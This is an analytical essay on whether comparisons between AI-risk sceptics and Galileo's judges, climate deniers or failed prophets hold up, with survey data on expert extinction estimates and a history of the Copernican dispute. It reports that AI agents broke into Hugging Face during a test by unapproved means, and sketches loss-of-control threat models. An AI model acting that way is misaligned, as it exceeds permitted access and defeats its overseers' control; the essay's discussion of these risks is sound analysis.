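# Comparing AI-Risk Scepticism with Earlier Resistance to Science: Galileo and Other Precedents as Evidence

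## What AI-risk warnings claim and how far experts agree

An AI-risk warning is a forecast that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may cause very large harm, up to human extinction, if people build or use it without adequate safeguards. AI-risk scepticism is doubt, for good or bad reasons, that such harm is likely, near or worth acting on now. People who warn of AI risk have compared sceptics to Galileo's judges, tobacco companies and physicists who thought atomic power impossible. Sceptics reply by citing failed prophecies and past panics. Judging these comparisons requires knowing what the warnings claim, what sceptics doubt and how far AI researchers agree.

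### The claims

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which may be why more than 300 AI scientists could sign it.

Longer versions of the warning mostly describe a loss of control. The Los Angeles Times explained in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that an AI system may take dangerous or illegal steps to reach a goal people set for it. This matters more as companies and armies delegate more decisions to AI and as the systems get better at hacking and biology. In the worst case, the people nominally in charge can no longer correct or stop what they have built. The International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill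 Humans* that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind current AI, has listed engineered viruses, cyberattacks and persuasion as possible routes to disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that developers who build superhuman AI with present methods cannot make it keep the goals they train into it, and that everyone dies as a result.

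Most of the percentages that people attach to these claims are not comparable, because they cover different periods or assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Others attribute to him a personal figure above 50%, which is consistent with the lower one if it covers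 a longer period.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

For most of the two years before July 2026, people who predicted an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the public argument, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were gambling with other people's lives.

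Hubinger backed him publicly. So did Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Within days, The Express Tribune reported an opinion poll on the issue in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

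Members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, an independent body formed in 2025 that informs United Nations deliberations, replied on 21 September. The Straits Times reported what they told journalists in New York in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, objected to a debate in which either everybody dies or nothing much matters. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked people to separate what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from that evidence, where experts still disagree. Bengio himself signed the 2023 statement and has described the industry's present course as Russian roulette with humanity, so both sceptics and those who warn of AI risks can use his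 distinction.

### Findings and warnings

A finding is something somebody has observed or explained, whereas a warning is a prediction of what will happen if people do something or fail to do it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) contains both. Its finding is that in 2023 the best AI systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and that they now complete tasks that take hours to days. Other researchers can repeat the tests. The paper also cites "tentative extrapolations", which forecast that AI systems will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. To get from this forecast to extinction, one must also assume that automated research produces systems beyond human control, that these systems act against people on a vast scale, and that nobody stops them in time. Each step may be plausible, but nobody has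 observed the whole sequence.

Extrapolation doesn't make a warning guesswork. An engineer who says a cracked bridge will fall is also extrapolating, but from a long record of beams that broke under load. No such record exists for AI systems more capable than people, so warnings about them depend much more on argument.

Warnings also differ from findings in when anyone can check them. Irving (2026) stated the difficulty in the title of his essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* "until it's too late". Nobody can confirm a forecast of extinction beforehand, and there would be no survivors to confirm it later. If people heed the warning and no disaster follows, a doubter can still say that none was coming. Forecasts also depend on how people are expected to respond to the danger. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* observed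 that some low estimates of the danger surely assume that governments will ban or curb the technology. Such an estimate reflects confidence that governments will act, so we can learn little from it about how dangerous unregulated AI would be.

### What the sceptics doubt

Some sceptics doubt the timing but may accept the rest of the warning. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, told a September briefing that nothing so far supports talk of an imminent threat to humanity's existence, but he was worried about cybersecurity and the lack of regulation, according to SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026). In an online survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 52.4% thought that human-level AI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii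 avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

Others doubt that a capable system would escape control, or that an escape would end in mass death. Some members of an expert panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to only part of this doubt. A large group of AI agents pursued an assigned task by means that nobody had approved, which is the first step of the loss-of-control story. The break-in did not test whether such agents could defeat a determined effort to stop them.

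A third group thinks that present harms deserve attention first, and some add that talk of extinction serves the companies as marketing. Their best evidence is a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worries them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, against 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. She answers her title's question by saying that the survey "suggests not", which seems too strong. The answers were so scattered that even the most common worry drew only about one in nine researchers, and a further 4% named the alignment and control of AI systems. More importantly, the figure is better evidence of researchers' priorities than of how likely they think extinction is, since a researcher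 can put the chance at one in ten and still worry most about fake news.

Each of these doubts should be compared with a different precedent. A physicist who thought a device was fifty years away made a different mistake from one who thought it was impossible, and both differ from an official who had more urgent matters to deal with.

### How divided the experts are

Both sides cite the Expert Survey on Progress in AI more than any other survey. The research group AI Impacts, which explains the survey in its *FAQ*, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, on the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026), describes the results in detail. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About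 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers. The median estimate of the chance that AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high figures.

The spread of answers is more informative than the median. According to Hanania, a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70% in the 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models, and nine in ten gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models are probably repeating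 published polls and other human writing. A reader who asks a chatbot may therefore get the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

There are good reasons not to lean hard on the 10%:

- Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and some stayed away on purpose. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 round because he thought its questions took the existential-risk view for granted, as he told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did likewise, the figures are too high.
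- Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they did. It is hard to say which way this pushes the result.
- Wording matters a great deal. Asked when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents put the even-odds date at 2042. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, the date became 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain a gap of 56 years between two such similar events.
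- The answers are older than the incidents of summer 2026, so nobody can read the effect of those incidents from them.

Newer studies cover other events. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave judgments over three rounds. The Cybernews survey is the most recent and by far the smallest.

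| Source | Answers collected | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of human power, no deadline | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median expert 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median expert 62% |
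| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | "Catastrophic" outcome, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Playtech, on Cybernews | October 2026 | Self-improving AI as a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible |

A headline about a "10% risk of AI catastrophe" could be based on the first, second or fourth row, and the events in those rows range from $100 billion in losses to human extinction. In the second row, the same panel's estimate rises fivefold when its members assume rapid progress, so two experts may disagree about catastrophe largely because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, experts expect AI to improve across many scientific fields by 2028–2030 but disagree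 about how much and when, and about how well anyone can predict sudden jumps in ability.

Researchers also disagree about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% were most optimistic about a future with faster AI development than today's, 34% about one with slower development, and 29% about one with the current pace, although 72% wanted more safety research. In the Cybernews sample, almost four in ten wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that more than half wanted either to slow development or to stop it altogether.

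### What follows from the division

Denial means rejecting a well-supported finding for reasons other than the evidence. AI research has produced findings that a person could deny, such as that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Another finding is that about half of the surveyed researchers give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, though this concerns researchers' opinions and not the behaviour of machines. The claim that AI will kill everyone is not a finding. A person who puts the chance at 1% agrees with a quarter of the researchers who answered, and calling that person a denier would require showing that something other than evidence produced the figure.

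In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a section of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares read the disagreement among experts as a sign of an immature field. They grant that immaturity usually means safety, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built a bomb. They argue that AI companies are in a different position because they grow their systems by training and do not understand how the resulting systems work inside. They contrast the disagreement over AI with the Manhattan Project, where "roughly 100 of 100" scientists would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of catastrophe.

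That number is a guess, and the comparison is uneven because the number concerns war with a weapon whose workings physicists understood, while the AI forecasts concern systems that nobody has yet built. It is reasonable to infer from expert disagreement that the field is immature. But that immaturity undermines confident forecasts of doom as much as confident reassurance, and the supplement concedes that disagreement alone does not establish the book's thesis.

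An October 2026 Bloomberg editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, argues that extinction is "far from an expert consensus" and that recent incidents came from flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can fix. It concludes that the evidence supports prudence, with disclosure rules, outside audits and clearer liability, but not panic. The surveys support the claim about consensus. The editorial's further claim that numerous technical analyses have found extinction threats implausible is weaker, because it names none of them. It also doesn't address how high the disputed estimates are. Researchers who disagree about whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 25% have no consensus, but even a 1% chance of everyone dying would be alarming. The lack of consensus that extinction is likely is therefore compatible with much more concern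 than the word "prudence" suggests.

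## First step: state who is being compared with whom

Any comparison with Galileo likens someone today to Galileo, someone else to his judges, and a current claim to the claim that the Earth moves. Writers on AI seldom state who is being compared with whom, and since 1950 they have made these comparisons in ways that contradict one another. Writing a comparison out as numbered premises and a conclusion helps readers see which premise the argument depends on most. That premise is in italics in the arguments below.

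### Turing's two uses of Galileo

The comparison is about as old as the debate over thinking machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950), a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation, and then answered a series of objections. The first was the theological objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given only to people, so no machine can think. Turing replied in theological terms that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, and could do the same for a machine.

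Only then did he turn to history. In Galileo's time, he wrote, people argued that two biblical verses were enough to refute Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the sun. In one the sun stands still for Joshua, and in the other God fixes the Earth on its foundations. The argument looks futile today, he said, but "when that knowledge was not available it made a quite different impression." He was granting that people who relied on the verses were not obviously fools, given what they could know. The argument runs roughly as follows:

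1. People once took scripture to refute Copernicus, and later knowledge showed that the argument was worthless.
2. *The theological objection to thinking machines is an argument of the same kind.*
3. So it gives little reason to believe that machines cannot think.

Turing removed one objection to the idea that machines can think and left the question open. He did not treat believers' denial of the idea as evidence for it, which makes his comparison sounder than most of those that followed.

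In the same paper, Turing distrusted generalising from narrow experience. He argued that people who have seen thousands of clumsy, single-purpose machines conclude that all machines must be like that, much as English children decide that everybody speaks English. He thought human works and customs were poor material for this kind of reasoning unless one looked at a very large sample. His caution applies equally to generalising from a few persecuted geniuses or a few failed prophecies.

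A year later he used the Galileo comparison differently. Turing (1951) asked listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were possible, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He said that building them would meet great opposition "unless we have advanced greatly in religious toleration from the days of Galileo", and he also expected opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. A few sentences later he predicted that the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

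In Turing's comparison, Galileo is therefore the person who builds the machine, and anyone who wants to stop the work for fear of the consequences is on the side of the Church. Yet his forecast in the same talk is close to what people who warn of AI risk say today, so they can quote him as someone who foresaw the danger early, while an AI company quotes him against them. Commentators disagree about how far he was joking. In another BBC talk that year he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", which suggests that he meant at least some of it. However, he had ended the 1950 paper hoping that machines would come to compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

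### The Galileo gambit

Many later speakers have used Galileo less carefully. In a Republican presidential debate on 7 September 2011, Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, argued that climate science was not settled. A group of scientists had called it fact, he said, but "Galileo got outvoted for a spell". Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against climate science, records the remark in *Contrasting climate denial with evidence-based Galileo*. The article also mentions Australia's Galileo Movement, whose founders named Galileo as their inspiration and called global warming a "fabrication".

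Perry's remark is an example of the Galileo gambit, the fallacy of arguing that a claim is probably right because experts or authorities reject it, as they once rejected Galileo:

1. Authorities rejected Galileo's claim that the Earth moves, and he was right.
2. Experts reject my claim.
3. *Claims that experts reject usually turn out to be right.*
4. So my claim is probably right.

People who use the gambit leave out the third premise because it is easy to refute. Experts also reject perpetual-motion machines and most home-made cures for cancer. A reader commenting on the Skeptical Science page quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown".

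In May 2026 an essay in the magazine Palladium described the gambit slightly differently, as a fallacy that "conflates scientific criticism with undue persecution". It lists enthusiasts for alternative medicine, vaccine and climate sceptics, and conspiracy theorists among the gambit's users. The two mistakes tend to occur together, because once a person has decided that criticism is persecution, every new critic seems to confirm their claim. But the essay also grants that scientists have legitimate worries about gatekeeping and about funders who shut out unwelcome ideas. Someone who uses the gambit may still be right, but the rejection of a claim is not evidence for it, so the claim needs other support.

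Skeptical Science calls Perry's comparison "exactly backwards", because religious and political authorities, not fellow scientists, suppressed Galileo, and because climate sceptics are now defending an old belief against new evidence. It instead likens Galileo to Svante Arrhenius, who predicted in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Guy Callendar, who told the Royal Meteorological Society in 1938 that the warming had begun. Neither man persuaded many experts at the time.

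The reversed comparison is no better than Perry's as evidence about the climate, because Arrhenius's rejection no more supports global warming than Galileo's supports Perry's claim. The support comes from research described later on the same page, and a reader who knows that research doesn't need the comparison with Galileo. Gilbert Plass calculated that more carbon dioxide would block more heat, Roger Revelle and Hans Suess found that the oceans could not quickly absorb the extra gas, and David Keeling measured its rise in the air.

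### AI-risk scepticism as denial

The fullest comparison between AI-risk sceptics and people who reject science comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorts the sceptics' objections into six groups. He suggests that some sceptics lack the relevant expertise, some have not read the literature, and some have a financial interest, like tobacco and oil companies. He defines AI-risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He says he adapted this wording from descriptions of other science denial, and his footnote cites Wikipedia's article on climate change denial.

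1. People who reject the consensus of climate scientists without good evidence are in denial.
2. *Scientists have reached a comparable consensus on AI risk.*
3. AI-risk sceptics reject that consensus without good evidence.
4. So AI-risk sceptics are in denial.

Yampolskiy soon withdraws much of this argument. He reserves "pure denialism" for people who deny that existing AI systems carry risks. He accepts "skepticism" as the reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. Warnings of extinction are mostly about such systems, so his concession covers most of the dispute.

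He does not always keep to it. Later in the survey he calls the legitimacy of risk from uncontrolled AI "undeniable", and writes that a sharp person could hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. That would mean almost no informed people disagree, although he also mentions that Oren Etzioni, one of the sceptics he cites, was an early leader in AI safety.

The second premise requires a consensus, and Yampolskiy describes two. The first is a broad agreement, within and beyond the AI safety community, that people should devote resources to making AI safe. He cites open letters with thousands of signatures, industry coalitions and new research centres. The AI Impacts survey supports this claim fairly well, since most respondents wanted more safety research. But this is an agreement about what to do, so someone who would rather spend the money on malaria is not denying a scientific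 finding.

The other, which he quotes from his own earlier paper, is a "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community on superintelligent AI risk". Many people go into AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement is expected and is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

Yampolskiy partly answers this by pointing out that we ask oncologists about cancer, not lawyers or business executives, and that a person can know everything about cement without knowing where to put the emergency exits. Building AI and judging its dangers are indeed different skills. But oncologists have seen how their patients fared, and climate scientists have compared their predictions with measured temperatures. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on superintelligent AI, which is the reason he gives for calling doubts about it scepticism. The same survey found that AI researchers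 more widely are far from agreeing on the chance of extinction. The climate comparison therefore fails at its second premise, at least for the warnings that matter most.

Yampolskiy's paper also contains the opposite comparison. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, and that AI safety began outside universities for that reason. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was sceptical overall about large-scale loss of control. His reply is that facts "are not subject to a vote". He cites continental drift and quantum mechanics as cases where most scientists were wrong just before a major change of theory. In this second comparison the people who warn are the dissenting minority:

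1. Most scientists have sometimes been wrong just before a major change of theory.
2. Most AI researchers are sceptical of AI-risk warnings.
3. *The majority's opinion is therefore no evidence either way.*
4. So their scepticism gives no reason to doubt the warnings.

This avoids the Galileo gambit, because he does not claim that rejection makes the warnings more likely to be true. But the italicised step goes too far. Majorities of scientists can sometimes be wrong and still be right often enough for their opinion to be evidence. His argument also requires expert agreement to be strong evidence when he defines denial, and no evidence when the experts disagree with him. He could reconcile the two by saying that only safety specialists count, but his argument would then depend on how reliable those specialists are. To his credit, he discloses that he would benefit if the field grew. He also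 suggests that "impartial juries of non-peers", scientists from other fields, should weigh the evidence, which would be a better test than either comparison.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with almost the same title, does not use consensus to distinguish denialists from sceptics. It calls people denialists if they dismiss the idea that AI is dangerous, and sceptics if they accept that it could do harm but doubt how much. This distinction is easier to apply because it depends only on what a person claims. However, someone who studied the evidence carefully and concluded that the danger was negligible would count as a denialist, even though a charge of denial ought to be about the reasons for a view.

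Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also object to historical comparisons, but only to some of them. Using the past to predict AI's future "in favor of skepticism of risk", they write, "stands on shaky ground". Yet they dismiss people who call further advances impossible by pointing out that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. That is an argument from the past too, so if AI is too unusual for precedents to be useful, their own precedent doesn't support their case.

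### AI-risk warnings as religion

Doubters also claim science for their side. Yampolskiy lists dozens of insults they have used about AI-risk warnings, including "technopanic", "nerd Apocalypse" and "crypto-religious". He cites only a Wikipedia article for "crypto-religious", which is poor evidence of who makes that charge, but other writers have made it under their own names.

Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, published on a site of the Social Science Research Council, compares AI-doom scenarios with older stories about the end of the world. He concludes that they matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". The newsletter writer who publishes as Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, makes the charge in the title and declares at the start: "I believe in Science, and I believe in evidence-based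 decision-making." Where Yampolskiy's sceptics reject science, here the people who warn of AI risk reject it. Set out in full, the comparison is:

1. Religious prophets have foretold the end of the world without evidence.
2. AI-risk warnings resemble those prophecies, with a being of immense power and a coming age of either ruin or abundance.
3. *A forecast that resembles a prophecy in its story is also like one in its lack of evidence.*
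4. So policymakers can largely disregard AI-risk warnings.

The third premise is false as a general rule. A description of nuclear war also sounds like the Book of Revelation, yet nuclear warheads exist. The resemblance may help explain why people find a story gripping. It is also a fair reason to examine the evidence for the story more closely, but not a substitute for doing so.

Calling a warning about AI religious does not refute it, and sceptics are entitled to the same protection. The second objection Turing answered in 1950, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. Some doubters today may well have the same motive, but guessing at their fear does not refute their arguments.

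### People who missed a revolution

People who urge readers to take up AI faster often make a different comparison, with contemporaries who failed to notice the Industrial Revolution. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, an essay from around 2025, the political scientist Yascha Mounk likens people who belittle AI today to an observer so absorbed in molehills that he misses a mountain. He thinks the power of the steam engine and the spinning jenny should have been obvious in early nineteenth-century Manchester. His main example is Jia Tolentino, who wrote in The New Yorker that AI was "frankly gross to me" and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. He compares her to a nineteenth-century priest who calls the railways the devil's work and boasts of never having ridden on one. The priest seems to be a stock figure, since Mounk does not name him.

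1. The power of the new industrial machines was plain to see, and people who ignored it misjudged their own time.
2. *The power of AI is just as plain to see now.*
3. Some writers ignore or belittle it.
4. So those writers misjudge their own time.

Here, at least, anyone can test the premise directly, because Mounk points to what AI systems do in translation, chess, coding and medical diagnosis. The history adds little to that evidence. It also depends on hindsight, because people forget the observers who rightly ignored inventions that came to nothing.

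Mounk is mostly writing about people other than AI-risk sceptics, which is the larger problem with using his comparison against them. His three kinds of denialist think that AI is incompetent, that it merely imitates language, or that it will have little effect on the economy. These doubts about ability and impact often lead to doubts about danger, since a useless machine seems unlikely to kill everyone. But someone could agree with Mounk about AI's abilities and impact and still expect it to stay under control. Turning his comparison into a warning would require the further claim that a technology this important is likely to be catastrophic, and the Industrial Revolution gives little support for that.

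Mounk also uses the precedent selectively. Economists have told him that earlier inventions created new jobs to replace the ones they destroyed. He accepts that this has been right every time so far, but replies that no earlier machine could outdo most people at most tasks. He then compares the economists to Thomas Malthus, whose theory of population fitted history up to his own day and failed afterwards. People in these debates more often cite Malthus as a doomsayer who predicted famine. Mounk presents him instead as someone who trusted the past too much, and both descriptions are partly true.

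In a newsletter essay written after June 2025, Malone and Malone take their precedents from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whose 1962 book made "paradigm shift" a common phrase. They begin with a 1949 psychology experiment that Kuhn discussed, in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to 28 students. A few cards were deliberately wrong, such as a red six of spades, but the students confidently reported ordinary cards. The Malones say the public makes the same mistake when it takes AI for a better search engine. Robert Malone also says that funders neglected his early work on using RNA as a drug, and that others later received the money and the prizes.

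In this version the established institutions are journals and universities that restrict AI, and the warnings come partly from powerful companies. Malone and Malone write that the major AI corporations have "amplified public and legislative concerns about AI safety" while asking for rules that smaller rivals may struggle to meet. Whether that is so is a question about the companies' conduct, on which playing cards have no bearing. In any case the experiment fits the opposite view just as well. A person who believes that AI is dangerous can argue that the public sees a familiar piece of software and so overlooks the danger. Written out, the argument has a gap in an obvious place:

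1. People tend to mistake unfamiliar things for familiar ones.
2. *AI is an unfamiliar thing of the particular kind that I describe.*
3. So people who see AI differently from me are probably mistaken.

The experimenters knew which cards were wrong because they had made them. With AI, that is the point in dispute.

An Italian opinion piece that was online by June 2026 also draws on Galileo. In *Davanti alla nuova Inquisizione* ("Before the new Inquisition"), Nicolini imagines himself on trial before ministries, regulators, churchmen, professors and ethics committees. He tells them he is guilty of showing them "a new telescope", meaning AI, which looks into their own archives and exposes their waste. He accepts that AI needs rules, but he thinks the talk of ethics and safety hides a fear of losing a monopoly on interpreting reality.

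1. Galileo's judges acted out of fear for their authority, and they were wrong.
2. *People who want to restrain AI act out of the same fear.*
3. So their objections to AI are probably wrong too.

This comparison assigns the same roles as Turing's 1951 talk but leaves out his forecast that the machines would take control. Nicolini offers no evidence about the regulators' motives. Even if he showed that they were afraid, his conclusion would not follow, because frightened officials can be right about a danger. His claim about the telescope is more useful because it can be tested. To find out whether AI can detect waste in government files, an official could let it search a sample and have people check the results, without first settling who resembles the Inquisition.

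### One more failed prophecy

The comparison that suits AI-risk sceptics best has no Galileo in it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), published in April, puts fear of AI at the end of a series of popular predictions that industrial technology was about to destroy civilisation. Nuclear war was supposed to kill everyone, pollution and the exhaustion of resources to leave a wasteland, overpopulation to bring mass starvation, and global warming to make the planet too hot for human life. A sceptic can turn the series into an argument:

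1. People have repeatedly predicted that technology would destroy civilisation, and civilisation is still here.
2. *The AI-risk warning is another prediction of the same kind, with no better support.*
3. So AI will probably not destroy civilisation either.

The second premise depends on what kind of prediction each item was. A forecast that hundreds of millions will starve by a given year is wrong if the year passes and they have not starved. The warning about nuclear war was mostly about what would happen if such a war broke out, and since none has, it has never been tested. Many AI-risk warnings are conditional in the same way.

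Palladium's series of dooms also includes climate change, on which Yampolskiy modelled his definition of denial. Yampolskiy treats climate change as a finding that deniers wrongly rejected, which led to dangerous delays. The two views do not strictly contradict each other, because a person can accept the very strong evidence that carbon dioxide from human activity is warming the planet and still reject the much more extreme forecast that the planet would become too hot for human life. Anyone who cites climate change as a precedent for AI therefore has to say whether the AI-risk warning is supposed to resemble the finding or the forecast.

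## Check the history: the dispute over a moving Earth

Galileo had strong evidence against the oldest form of Earth-centred astronomy but no proof that the Earth moves, and the best astronomers on the other side had measurements he could not explain. People who compare someone to Galileo usually assume, wrongly, that he had proved the Earth's motion and that his opponents rejected the proof. The scientific dispute began in 1543, when Nicolaus Copernicus published his theory, and some of its questions stayed open until the 1830s. The Church's proceedings against Galileo ran from 1615 to 1633 and mainly concerned a separate question, whether an astronomer could set aside the accepted reading of the Bible.

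### Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho Brahe

In Ptolemy's ancient system, the Sun, Moon, planets and stars all circle a motionless Earth. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns once a day and circles the Sun once a year. Many astronomers admired his book and used it to improve their predictions. Yet by 1600 no more than a dozen serious astronomers had given up the belief that the Earth stands still, according to Scientific American's *The Case against Copernicus* (2014).

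In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed a third system, in which the Sun, Moon and stars circle the Earth while the planets circle the Sun. This is Copernicus's arrangement with the Earth held still instead of the Sun, so both systems predict the same positions for the Sun, Moon and planets as seen from Earth. Tycho admired the elegance of Copernicus's mathematics and kept it. His system also avoided the question of what could drive the Earth, which he called a "hulking, lazy body", around the Sun, a question nobody could answer before Isaac Newton. Astronomers since Aristotle had supposed that heavenly bodies are made of a special substance that naturally moves in circles, whereas rocks fall and then stop.

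Galileo turned a telescope on the sky in 1609 and soon found that Venus has phases like the Moon's. In Ptolemy's system Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so we should only see it as a crescent. Galileo also saw it nearly full, which is possible only if it passes behind the Sun. Venus therefore circles the Sun, and Ptolemy was wrong. But Venus circles the Sun in Tycho's system too, so the phases could not show whether the Earth moves. The moons that Galileo found around Jupiter could not show this either. When he published his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* in 1632, he compared Copernicus's system with Ptolemy's and ignored Tycho's, which was by then the serious competitor.

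Some people did reject what the telescope showed. According to a review of Maurice Finocchiaro's *Retrying Galileo* in American Scientist (2006), a few contemporaries refused to look through it, but they were followers of Aristotle, not Church scholars. The Jesuit astronomers in Rome had their own telescopes and had confirmed the discoveries by April 1611. Two years later Cosimo Boscaglia, a professor at Pisa, told the mother of the Grand Duke of Tuscany that everything Galileo had found was true but that the Earth stood still. Rejecting Jupiter's moons after 1611 would have been denial of a well-supported finding, whereas Boscaglia accepted the findings and doubted the inference that the Earth moves.

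### The star-size objection

If the Earth circles the Sun, we see the stars from opposite sides of its orbit every six months, so their positions should shift slightly, an effect called annual parallax. For almost three centuries after Copernicus, nobody could convincingly measure it. Copernicus answered that the stars are so far away that the shift is too small to see. He was right, but Tycho thought one consequence of this answer was absurd.

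To the naked eye, stars seem to have a width. Graney (2011), in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*, quotes an encyclopaedia article of 1836 that puts it between a quarter of an arcminute and two arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, or about a thirtieth of the Moon's apparent width. Suppose that a star looks one arcminute wide, and that its position shifts by less than one arcminute as the Earth crosses from one side of its orbit to the other:

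1. The star's apparent width is its true width divided by its distance.
2. Its shift is the width of the Earth's orbit divided by the same distance.
3. The shift is smaller than the apparent width, so the orbit must be narrower than the star.
4. The orbit is about 300 million kilometres across and the Sun about 1.4 million, so the star is more than 200 Suns across.

Moving the stars farther away makes this worse. For the shift to stay below one arcminute, the star must be more than 3,400 orbit-widths away. At ten times that distance, the shift would fall to a tenth of an arcminute, but the star would have to be over 2,000 Suns across to look as wide as it does. Tycho's own system avoids the problem. The Earth stays still, so the stars should show no shift, and they can lie just beyond Saturn and be about as large as the Sun and the bigger planets.

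Tycho believed that the Sun was 1,150 Earth radii away, about a twentieth of the true distance. The error hardly affects the result, because the number of Suns that would fit across the orbit depends only on how wide the Sun looks, which is half a degree.

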